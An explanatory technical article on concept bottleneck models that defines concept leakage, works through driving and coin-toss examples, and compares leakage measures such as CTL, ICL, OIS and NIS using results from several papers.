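# Concept leakage in concept bottleneck models, and whether a named variable can serve as a symbol

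## Concept bottleneck models and what their named variables are meant to do

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen and named, such as "bone spurs" or "black wings", and then predicts its answer from those concepts. An ordinary neural network also computes numbers between its input (the pixels of an X-ray, say) and its answer (a grade of arthritis), but those numbers have no agreed meaning. In a CBM, each number in one layer is labelled with a concept, so a radiologist can read the layer and change any value they disagree with.

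Researchers built face and animal recognizers along these lines in 2009, before the design had its current name, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by resizing one layer of a network to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit toward its own concept. This method works on almost any network.

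The input is x, the correct answer is y, and c is the list of true concepts, meaning the values a human annotator gives for that input. The concept encoder g turns x into a list of concept scores, and the label predictor f turns those scores into an answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the answer only through the scores.

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was grading the severity of knee arthritis on a four-step scale, using 36,369 observations of X-rayed knees. The ten concepts were signs that radiologists already look for. They covered bone spurs and hardened bone on the thigh bone and shin bone, and narrowing of the joint space, each recorded separately for the inner and outer side of the knee. The second task was identifying which of 200 species a photographed bird belonged to, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape.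 Crowdworkers labeled these attributes and could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled "black wings", all of them were given that label. The bird concepts therefore describe the species rather than the individual bird, whereas the knee concepts describe a particular knee.

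### A driving example

Suppose a driving CBM takes a camera image and has two concepts, "obstacle ahead" and "wet road", and one decision, whether to brake now. If there is an obstacle, the car should brake at once when the road is wet or slopes downhill, because both lengthen the stopping distance. On a dry, level road it can wait a little. Obstacles, wet roads and downhill slopes each occur half the time, independently of one another, so there are eight equally common kinds of scene, and the car should brake in three of them. The camera image shows the slope, but neither concept records it.

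Real driving data is similar but larger. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, collected 22,924 five-second clips and had annotators label them with four actions, such as "stop/slow down", and 21 explanations, such as "Obstacle: person" and "Traffic light is green". The dataset has no wet-road label, so the wet-road concept used here is invented. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, trained a CBM on the last frame of each clip, with the 21 explanations as its concepts. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) used a concept bottleneck to predict a vehicle's control commands, with results competitive with black-box models.

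The network that Xu and colleagues built for their own data predicted actions and explanations side by side from the same internal features, so it was not a CBM. Overwriting its "Obstacle: person" output would not have changed the action. A CBM computes the action from the concepts, so the same edit can change it.

### Three ways to train the two stages

Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the truth. A CBM has a concept loss L_C, which measures the error in its concept scores, and a task loss L_Y, which measures the error in its final answer. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways, each summed over the training examples.

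- Independent training chooses g to minimize L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, chooses f to minimize L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, freezes it, and then chooses f to minimize L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training chooses f and g together to minimize L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), where λ is a weight that sets how much the concepts count against the answer.

In independent training, the label predictor learns from clean human labels and receives the encoder's concept scores only when the model is in use. In the driving example, it would learn that "obstacle, wet road" always goes with braking, that "no obstacle" never does, and that "obstacle, dry road" does half the time, so its best prediction for that last case is 50 percent. In sequential training, the label predictor learns from the finished encoder's scores, so it can adjust to the encoder's errors (if "wet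 road" scores run low at night, for instance). Joint training is the only method in which the encoder also gets feedback about the answer, which can change the scores themselves. The joint model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concept labels as λ shrinks toward zero, and approaches the sequential model as λ grows without limit. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

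The table below gives their errors on held-out data. The knee column shows root mean square error in grades, on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Knee grade error | Bird species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it did on the bird task, where joint training recovered most of the loss. The three models recognized the attributes about equally well, so better recognition may explain only part of the joint model's gain in species accuracy.

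### Probabilities, logits, hard concepts and vectors

A concept score can take several forms. The encoder's raw output for a yes-or-no concept is usually a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), converts the logit to a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of 4 becomes 0.98. A model that passes the logit or the probability to the label predictor uses soft concepts. A model that first rounds the probability to 0 or 1 uses hard concepts, so its label predictor receives 1 for both 0.55 and 0.99.

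Whether a model passes logits or probabilities to its label predictor affects accuracy. The sequential and joint bird models of Koh and colleagues passed on logits. When they switched the joint model to probabilities, species error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent, and they suspected that squeezing the logits into the range from 0 to 1 made training harder. The terms for these models have since become narrower. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) reserve "hard CBM" for an independently trained model that passes on zeros and ones. They use "soft CBM" for a jointly trained model that passes on probabilities, and "logit CBM" for a jointly trained model that passes on logits.

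A concept can also be represented by a vector. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) proposes this variant for tasks where the listed concepts leave out information needed to predict the label. For each concept, the encoder produces one vector for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻), and from the pair it computes a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. A user reads p, but the mixture can carry far more information than whether the concept is present, because both vectors are computed from the image and differ from one image to the next.

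### Changing a concept by hand

Because the middle layer is labeled, a person can intervene by replacing a predicted concept with its true value and rerunning the label predictor. For example, the label predictor in the independently trained driving model might compute the probability of braking as o(1 + w)/2, where o is the obstacle score and w the wet-road score. (With true concepts this gives 1 for an obstacle on a wet road, one half for an obstacle on a dry road and 0 without an obstacle, as above.) The camera picks up a stalled van on a road with a thin film of water. The encoder outputs o = 0.8 and w = 0.1, so the probability of braking is 0.44, and a car that brakes above one half does not brake. A passenger who can see the water sets w to 1. The encoder does not run again, so o stays at 0.8, but the probability of braking rises to 0.8 and the car brakes.

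How a user corrects a concept depends on the form of its score. On the knee task, Koh and colleagues replaced the predicted value with the true one. For birds the scores were logits, and no finite logit gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so they set the logit to its 5th percentile over the training data when the attribute was absent and to its 95th when it was present. They also corrected related attributes together, because they reasoned that a person who looks at a wing will report its color rather than answer a separate yes-or-no question for each possible color. In a concept embedding model, the user changes p. If p was 0.1 and the concept is present, setting p to 1 gives the label predictor the pure "present" vector instead of a mixture that was nine-tenths "absent". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also made these corrections at random during training so that the label predictor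 would learn to respond to them.

In early results, replacing the predicted values of two knee concepts with the radiologists' values cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best, which makes sense because its label predictor had been trained on true values. The one exception was a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, where correcting the concepts slightly raised the error.

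An intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing in the world outside it. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling in a knee may accompany arthritis without causing it, but correcting the model's "swelling" score can still improve the predicted grade. Besides correcting mistakes, an intervention can give the model what Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes as a hint. For example, a radiologist who already knows that a patient has bone spurs can enter that fact before the model processes the X-ray.

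### How much the concepts tell about the answer

We can calculate whether two concepts are enough to decide when to brake. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible values of Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The car should brake in three of the eight scenes, so the entropy of the braking decision is about 0.954 bits.

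Mutual information, I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. If there is no obstacle, the car never brakes, so no uncertainty remains. If there is one, the car brakes in three scenes out of four, which leaves 0.811 bits. The average is 0.406 bits, so the true concept "obstacle ahead" carries about 0.55 bits about braking. "Wet road" alone carries about 0.05. Together they carry 0.70, more than the sum of the two, because a wet road affects braking only when there is an obstacle.

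That leaves a quarter of a bit. It comes from the scenes with an obstacle on a dry road, where the slope decides. The image shows the slope, so someone who has the concepts and then looks at the image learns 0.25 bits more about braking. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|C), and it is never negative. A concept set is complete when it is zero:

I(Y;X|C) = 0

A set of concepts is complete if, once you know their true values, the input gives no further information about the answer. The set {obstacle ahead, wet road} is not complete, and adding "downhill" would make it so. Without that third concept, even the best decision from the two true concepts is wrong in one scene out of eight. By the data processing inequality, a standard result that *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) applies to learned representations, nothing a network computes from an image can carry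 more information about the answer than the image does. Here the image carries 0.954 bits about braking and the true concepts carry 0.70, so the scores can carry up to about a quarter of a bit that the true concepts lack.

Whether a concept set is complete depends largely on how the task is set up. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 bird attributes as a complete set, and majority voting helps by giving every bird of a species the same attributes. By contrast, their celebrity photograph task has 256 classes but only six yes-or-no concepts, which allow 64 combinations and so cannot tell all the classes apart. In the knee data, most of the clinical signs had no annotations for patients who never reached grade 2 on the original scale. The concepts therefore could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, and Koh and colleagues changed the task by merging the two grades.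 Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that incomplete sets are the normal case outside benchmarks, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need.

### Two promises

A developer who labels a unit "obstacle ahead" implies two things. The first is that the unit's score is high when there is an obstacle and low when there isn't. The second is that the decision depends only on the named concepts, so two scenes with the same obstacles and the same wetness get the same decision, whatever the slope or the light. People rely on both when they reason with the names. For example, *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) uses the driving data with explicit rules over the 21 concepts, such as that it is not safe to move forward with pedestrians on the road. Proving something about a car from such a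 rule requires the variable "pedestrian" to stand for pedestrians and nothing else.

Held-out data can partly test the first promise. Koh and colleagues found that their models predicted about 3 percent of bird attributes wrongly, and that predicted and true knee concepts had an average correlation of at least 0.87. They took this as a sign that the scores matched the concepts, but warned that a skewed validation set can make a model look accurate when it relies on accidental correlations.

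The second promise is harder to keep. The architecture guarantees that the decision depends only on the *scores*, but in practice it often depends on more than the concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that training requires each score to predict its concept but does not stop it from carrying other information. There was a hint of this in 2020, when Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The joint CBM's species error was 48 percent, against 63 percent for the ordinary network, so the bottleneck did filter out some of the background. But the joint model's species error was more than double its error on ordinary photographs, and its attribute error had roughly doubled too, so some background information probably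 still got through the concept scores.

Some designers openly give up the second promise. Sawada and Nakamura trained a version of the driving model with nine unnamed variables next to the 21 named ones. Such a side channel can make up for an incomplete concept set, and on the bird task their version, which also had unnamed variables, reduced species error from 19.9 to 17.7 percent. But a user who reads every named concept no longer knows everything that went into the decision.

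## What counts as leakage, and how it is measured

Leakage is information in the concept scores that the true concepts do not contain and that the label predictor can use. It differs from a wrong concept prediction, and a model can have either fault without the other. If the driving model gives "wet road" a score of 0.1 on a wet road, the prediction is wrong and carries too little information about the road. If it gives 0.95 on wet roads that run downhill and 0.85 on wet roads that are level, both scores correctly indicate a wet road, but the difference between them also reveals the slope. Concept accuracy, the figure researchers usually report, detects only wrong predictions.

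### A perfect concept score that gives away the answer

Take a concept and an answer that have nothing to do with each other, like two separate tosses of a fair coin, and suppose an encoder produces these scores:

| True concept | Answer | Concept score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

Rounding the score gives the right concept every time, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. The true concept carries 0 bits of information about the answer, because the tosses are independent. The score carries the full 1 bit, because each of the four scores occurs with only one answer. Scores of 0.85 and 0.95 indicate the same concept but different answers, though a user would naturally read 0.85 as just slightly less confident.

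The label predictor determines how much of that bit reaches the prediction. The answer is 1 for the scores 0.95 and 0.15, and 0 for the scores 0.85 and 0.05. A predictor with a single cut-off, such as logistic regression on this one score, gets at most three of the four cases right. A small neural network can learn three cut-offs and get all four right. If the model rounds the score to 0 or 1 first, the label predictor can only guess.

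Parisini and colleagues found a milder version of this in trained models. They used two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is "yes" when at least one concept is present. In a hard CBM, the scores for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a bump near 0.5 where the model was unsure. In a soft CBM with λ = 1, the scores also varied with the second concept and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of the first concept's scores looked more like that of the answer than that of the concept. Yet with a cut-off of 0.5, the hard model and the λ = 1 model had essentially the same concept accuracy.

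### Comparing the scores with the whole list, or with one concept

Researchers agree that leakage is a surplus of information, but they disagree about what to measure the surplus against. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, compare all the scores together (Ĉ) with all the true concepts together (C):

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

This measure is the uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts, minus the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. In the coin example it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the driving example it is at most 0.25 bits, the uncertainty left once the two true concepts are known.

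*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead measures leakage as surplus accuracy, Λ = max(ACC_f − ACC_optimal, 0), where ACC_f is the model's accuracy and ACC_optimal is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. In the coin example Λ can reach 50 percentage points, since the true concept allows only guessing. In the driving example the best predictor is right in seven scenes out of eight, so Λ can reach 12.5 points. This definition is easy to explain, but it can miss leakage in a model that also makes mistakes. For example, a driving model might recover the slope perfectly from its scores but fail to brake in a third of the scenes where it should. It would then be right in seven scenes out of eight, the same as the best predictor, so Λ would be zero.

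Both definitions also give zero whenever the concept set is complete, even though a single score can still carry information about more than its own concept. In the experiment with two concepts and an either-or answer, the set is complete, but at λ = 0.01 the first concept's score was a very strong predictor of both the answer and the second concept. A user who corrects that score also overwrites this other information. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare each score with its own concept rather than the whole list of scores with the whole list of concepts.

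Almudévar and colleagues set the strictest standard, I(Z_j;X|C_j) = 0, where Z_j is the score for concept j, C_j is the true concept, and X is the input. Once you know the true concept, the score should give no further information about the image, whether or not that information bears on the answer. In most CBMs the score is a fixed function of the image, so only a score with one value for "present" and another for "absent" can meet this condition. A score of 0.99 for a van in sunshine and 0.7 for a van in fog violates it, although many users would welcome the difference as a sign of uncertainty. A wrong prediction on some images also violates it, so the condition does not separate errors from leakage. It describes an ideal concept variable, but nearly every soft concept fails it, so a pass or fail result is little help in choosing between models.

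Researchers also disagree about whether information has to be useful to count as leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage as spurious or task-irrelevant information in the concept scores, which is close to Almudévar and colleagues' view. Concept-task leakage, by contrast, includes only information about the answer.

Researchers also disagree about whether side channels count as leakage. Kalampalikis and colleagues exclude them from their definition, since a model with unnamed variables may legitimately do better than the true concepts allow. Espinosa Zarlenga counts them as a direct route for leakage. Keeping the two apart is useful because a side channel is visible in a model's design, whereas leakage is hidden in the values of named concepts.

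### Concept-task and interconcept leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues turned the concept-by-concept comparison into two scores. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i;y) − I(c_i;y)] / H(y))

where ĉ_i is the concept score and c_i the true concept. It is the extra information that the score has about the answer, as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

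ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)·H(c_j)))

Interconcept leakage measures how much more closely two concept scores are related than the two true concepts are. This measure and CTL both run from 0 to 1. Averaging CTL over concepts, or interconcept leakage over pairs of concepts, gives a figure for the whole model. In the coin example, CTL is 1.

The driving example gives less extreme numbers. Suppose the obstacle score is 0.95 when the car should brake, 0.85 when there is an obstacle but the car can wait, and 0.05 when the road is clear, while the wet-road score is either 0.95 or 0.05. Rounding each score gives the correct concept. But the obstacle score determines the braking decision, so it carries all 0.954 bits of information about it, compared with 0.549 for the true concept. Its CTL is therefore (0.954 − 0.549)/0.954, or about 0.42. The wet-road score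 has a CTL of 0, so the average is 0.21.

The obstacle score also carries information about the wet road, because most of the scenes where the car should brake are wet. The two scores have 0.156 bits of mutual information, although the true concepts are independent. The obstacle score has three possible values and an entropy of 1.406 bits, and the wet-road score has an entropy of 1 bit, so ICL is 0.156/√(1.406 × 1), or about 0.13.

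The amount of leakage measured depends on the comparison. The obstacle score has 0.41 bits of information about braking beyond what its own concept provides, but only 0.25 bits beyond what the whole concept list provides. The other 0.16 bits concern the wet road, which is already a separate concept in the list. A user who wants to know whether the obstacle score reflects only obstacles needs the 0.41 figure, while a user who wants to know whether the decision depends on something outside the list needs the 0.25 figure.

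CTL has a blind spot of its own. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y) = I(y;ĉ|c) − I(y;c|ĉ)

so the score subtracts what ĉ has lost about the answer from what it has added. Suppose the answer is one of four classes, fixed by two coin tosses, and the concept is the result of the first toss. If the score carries only the second toss, it has lost 1 bit about the answer and gained 1 bit, and CTL is zero. Parisini and colleagues interpret a negative difference as a sign of poor concept learning rather than leakage. That is reasonable, but poor concept learning can also hide real leakage, so CTL is easiest to interpret when concept accuracy is high.

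Figures from different papers may not be comparable either. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same two names but divides both terms of ICL by the entropies of the predicted scores. Suppose two true concepts share 0.5 bits and have entropies of 1 bit each, while their predicted scores share 0.8 bits and have entropies of 2 bits each. The formula of Parisini and colleagues gives 0.8/2 − 0.5/1 = −0.1, which they round up to zero. The 2026 formula gives (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15.

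Even within one paper, the two scores can rank a pair of models differently. Parisini and colleagues therefore call one model leakier than another only if both scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. When one score is higher and the other lower, they don't call either model leakier.

### Information that only two scores hold together

Leakage measures that consider one or two concepts at a time can miss information that several concept scores hold jointly. Suppose a model has two concepts, both coin tosses unrelated to the answer, and each concept score has a strong form (0.95 or 0.05) and a weak form (0.85 or 0.15). The first score is strong when the sun is on the left of the image. The second is strong when the sun is on the left and the answer is 1, or when neither is true. The sun is on the left half the time, regardless of the concepts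 and the answer.

Each score is strong half the time whichever answer is correct, so neither score alone gives any information about the answer, and CTL is 0 for both. The two scores are also independent, so ICL is 0. Concept accuracy is 100 percent. But the answer is 1 when both scores are strong or both are weak, and 0 otherwise. Together the scores therefore give the full bit of information about the answer, and a small neural network could learn to use it. The whole-list measure, I(Y;Ĉ|C), correctly gives 1 bit.

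It is unclear how often this happens in trained models. Parisini and colleagues describe such higher-order effects as generally subordinate, but CTL and ICL cannot test that because they involve at most two variables at a time.

### Older impurity scores

Before CTL and ICL, the main leakage measures were two scores from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). One of them, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), compares how well the model's score for one concept predicts the true value of another with how well the first concept's true value predicts it. For every ordered pair of concepts (i, j), OIS trains one small neural network to predict the true value of j from the score for i, and another to predict it from the true value of i. Each network is evaluated by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random case with concept j above a random case without it, so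 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With k concepts, OIS is 2/k times the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two sets of AUCs.

The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures how well a concept can be predicted from all the scores outside its niche. The niche is the group of scores most closely tied to the concept. The NIS is averaged over concepts and over many niche sizes. A value near one half means that the scores outside a niche predict its concept about as well as chance.

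Neither OIS nor NIS uses the answer, so neither can detect concept-task leakage. Both give a clean result for the pair of scores with the sun on the left, even though NIS was designed to find information spread over several scores. OIS also depends on networks that start from random weights, so its value varies between repeated calculations on the same model. Despite these problems, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* used OIS and NIS in 2026 as its evidence that a new training penalty reduces leakage.

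*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) tests whether changing parts of an image away from a concept changes that concept's score. The paper calls this effect locality leakage. On images with two objects, OIS and NIS indicated no impurity in any model, whether locality leakage was low or high, because both measures compare scores with true concepts and don't take into account which pixels the encoder used. CTL and ICL don't either, so they probably also miss locality leakage.

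### How the measures performed in tests

A good measure should give zero for a model that does not leak. Parisini and colleagues tested this with hard CBMs, reasoning that rounding and independent training prevent leakage by construction. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models on every dataset. OIS was about as high for hard models as for models that leaked a lot. NIS was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

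But the reference point is open to question, because Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found leakage, though weaker, in hard concepts too. For example, if the driving model's encoder misses exactly the obstacles on dry, level roads, its rounded obstacle score is right in seven scenes out of eight and identical to the braking decision. Independent training does not push the encoder toward mistakes that match the answer, but it does not rule them out. So the near-zero scores are good evidence that these hard models leaked little, but weaker evidence that hard models never leak.

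The next test used pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. Parisini and colleagues picked them so that one lost accuracy when they replaced all its concept scores with true values, and the other did not. The last column below shows that loss. It is the accuracy of a fresh label predictor trained on true concepts, minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor on the same true concepts. (The loss is a sign of leakage because it suggests that the label predictor relied on something the true concepts lack.)

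| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Synthetic table, logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites, logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes, soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
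| 3dshapes, soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The dSprites and 3dshapes datasets consist of computer-drawn shapes. In the last pair, both models recognized every concept and gave every answer correctly, but one lost two thirds of its accuracy when it received the true concepts. Surplus accuracy would also miss this difference, because the true concepts already allow 100 percent accuracy. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs, whereas OIS was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The paper also reports an AUC of about 0.2 for the answers of the two 3dshapes models. This is inconsistent with perfect accuracy and is probably an error, so the accuracy figures are a safer basis for comparison.

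Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit CBMs with different values of λ and checked whether each leakage score rose with the accuracy lost. The table shows the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. The five datasets give eight settings because the researchers ran each synthetic dataset twice, once with weakly related concepts and once with strongly related ones.

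| Setting | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Synthetic table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, weakly related concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, weakly related concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
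| Birds | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL beat OIS in all eight settings, and its correlation was statistically significant in each, though only just in one. The paper says ICL also beat OIS in every setting, but the table shows ICL slightly behind in three. CTL did worst on skin lesions, one of the two real datasets, where an r of 0.49 means it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in accuracy lost.

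There are two reasons to be careful with these correlations. First, λ affects both leakage and the response to correction, so some of the agreement may simply come from varying λ. Second, the researchers consider the response to correction a coarse measure of leakage. They argue that a loss of accuracy after correction always indicates leakage, but that a model can also leak without any loss. A leakage score that detected those cases too would correlate less well with the response to correction.

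### Estimating leakage from the whole list

The whole-list measure avoids the problem of information shared between scores, but it is harder to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the concept scores together. Each classifier's average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, estimates the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's error minus the second's.

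One test of a leakage estimate used artificial data with a controlled amount of leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first group of features determined the 50 or 200 true concepts, and the rest went into the concept scores as leaked information. A small random network then computed the probabilities of five possible answers from the true concepts and the leaked information. With more features in the first group, there was less left to leak, so the estimate should fall. The test covered 30 leakage levels, datasets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 examples, and two levels of noise.

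The estimates mostly fell as expected, but how reliably depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and builds each new one to correct the errors of the last, gave the clearest trend. A neural network with one hidden layer did reasonably well at low noise but became erratic at high noise. Estimates from a random forest, which averages many independent decision trees, often barely changed with the amount of leakage and were sometimes negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information.

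The negative values arise because a classifier's average error on new data is the true remaining uncertainty plus a penalty for the classifier's own imperfections. The estimated leakage is therefore the true leakage, plus the first classifier's penalty, minus the second's. The second classifier has more inputs and so more opportunity to overfit, and if its penalty is large enough, the estimate falls below zero. The same error can also make a positive estimate too low without anyone noticing. Makonnen and colleagues adjusted the classifiers' confidence to match their accuracy, but said that better calibration is still necessary.

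Their test also checked only the direction of the trend, not whether an estimate of, say, 0.3 bits is close to the true amount. Nearly all the work used constructed scores. In one preliminary experiment with trained soft CBMs, still on synthetic data, estimated leakage fell as λ rose, as expected.

The method can also count information that the model's label predictor cannot use, because the second classifier receives the true concepts and the scores, while the label predictor receives only the scores. In the coin example, logistic regression classifies three of four cases correctly from the score alone, and all four from the score and the true concept.

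### A model that scores almost zero because it bypasses its concepts

A low leakage score does not show that a model uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of drawn robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. Features such as head shape, antennae and feet determine a robot's type by a rule the researchers know, so they also know every true concept. They trained four kinds of model on 12 concepts, which covered only six of the ten foot shapes in the test, and then computed CTL and ICL.

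| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a random variable rather than a single value. The energy-based CBM learns an energy, a number that is low when an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together. Its leakage score was almost zero because, until a user corrects a concept, it predicts the answer from its encoding of the image, not from the concept scores. The concept scores may be free of leakage, but they can't explain a prediction that didn't depend on them.

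The standard CBM shows the opposite problem. Its CTL of 0.05 was about 30 times that of the energy-based model. But when Skirzyński and colleagues replaced its concept scores with its own 0-or-1 predictions, its accuracy did not change, so its label predictor was probably not using the extra information. The same replacement lowered the energy-based model's accuracy by 6 percentage points on the robots they edited, because it made the model rely on the concepts instead of the image. CTL and ICL measure what the scores contain, and a separate test is needed to show how the model uses them. The leakage figures come from a single training run per model, so small differences between rows may be noise.

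The figure for the concept embedding model is also hard to interpret because its label predictor receives vectors, not the probabilities that a user reads. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision lowered CTL and ICL on the probabilities, while the vectors came to carry more information about other concepts. Leakage scores computed on the probabilities can therefore be low while the vectors leak. Computing CTL on the vectors would not solve this, because the bias in mutual information estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the estimate for a one-dimensional true concept from the estimate for a vector would mix that bias with leakage.

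Parisini and colleagues instead compared vectors only with other vectors of the same size. This also let them define alignment leakage, which can arise when a model receives random corrections during training. A correction always selects whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the truth, so the model can learn to put more information about the answer into that vector than into the other. They found alignment leakage on the synthetic table and on birds, but not on the other three datasets.

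### What every measure needs

All the measures described here require annotated concept labels, and errors in those labels can look like leakage. Suppose a car should brake exactly when there is an obstacle, obstacles occur half the time, and annotators mislabel one scene in ten at random. The labels then carry 0.53 bits about braking. An encoder that has learned only the concept, and detects obstacles perfectly, carries 1 bit, so its CTL is 0.47 even though it has no leakage.

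Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 on concept-based models and examined the ten most used datasets. All ten had labels that were noisy, missing or subjective. The bird photographs, which 72 of the papers used, had all three problems. If a model's concepts have no human labels, nobody can compute any of these scores until someone annotates a sample.

The measures also need more data when they cover more variables at once. The 112 yes-or-no bird attributes allow about 5 × 10³³ combinations, and the dataset has 11,788 photographs, so nobody can estimate I(Y;Ĉ|C) by counting how often each answer occurs with each combination. Researchers can look at one or two scores at a time, which is manageable but misses information held jointly by three or more scores. They can also train classifiers on the whole list, but the result then depends on how good the classifiers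 are. Low CTL and ICL together with a low whole-list estimate are stronger evidence against leakage than any one of them, but only if the concept labels are reliable and the label predictor uses the concepts.

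## Why concept scores carry more than the concept

Leakage scores can show that a model leaks, but not why. Researchers first blamed joint training, which trains the encoder to predict the answer as well as the concepts. Joint training does cause leakage, but later experiments also found it in models whose encoders were never trained on the answer. Researchers traced additional leakage to missing concepts, label predictors that are too simple for the task, and score formats that can hold far more information than a yes or no.

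### How joint training rewards small distortions

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. But a jointly trained encoder can score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for images of cats and slightly lower for images of dogs, so the label predictor can tell them apart by comparing the two scores.

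This barely raises the concept loss, which for a concept that is present is usually −ln p, where p is the score. If both scores are 0.95, the losses add up to 0.1026. If one score is 0.97 and the other 0.93, they add up to 0.1030. Meanwhile the task loss can fall from 0.693, the loss for a fifty-fifty guess, to nearly zero. Havasi and colleagues point out that setting λ below 1 strengthens the incentive, since concept errors then count for less. On these numbers, though, the distortion would still lower the total loss with λ at 1,000. In practice a large λ discourages the distortion more than this arithmetic suggests, because it pushes both scores toward 1, and the label predictor needs very large weights to use the narrower gap between them.

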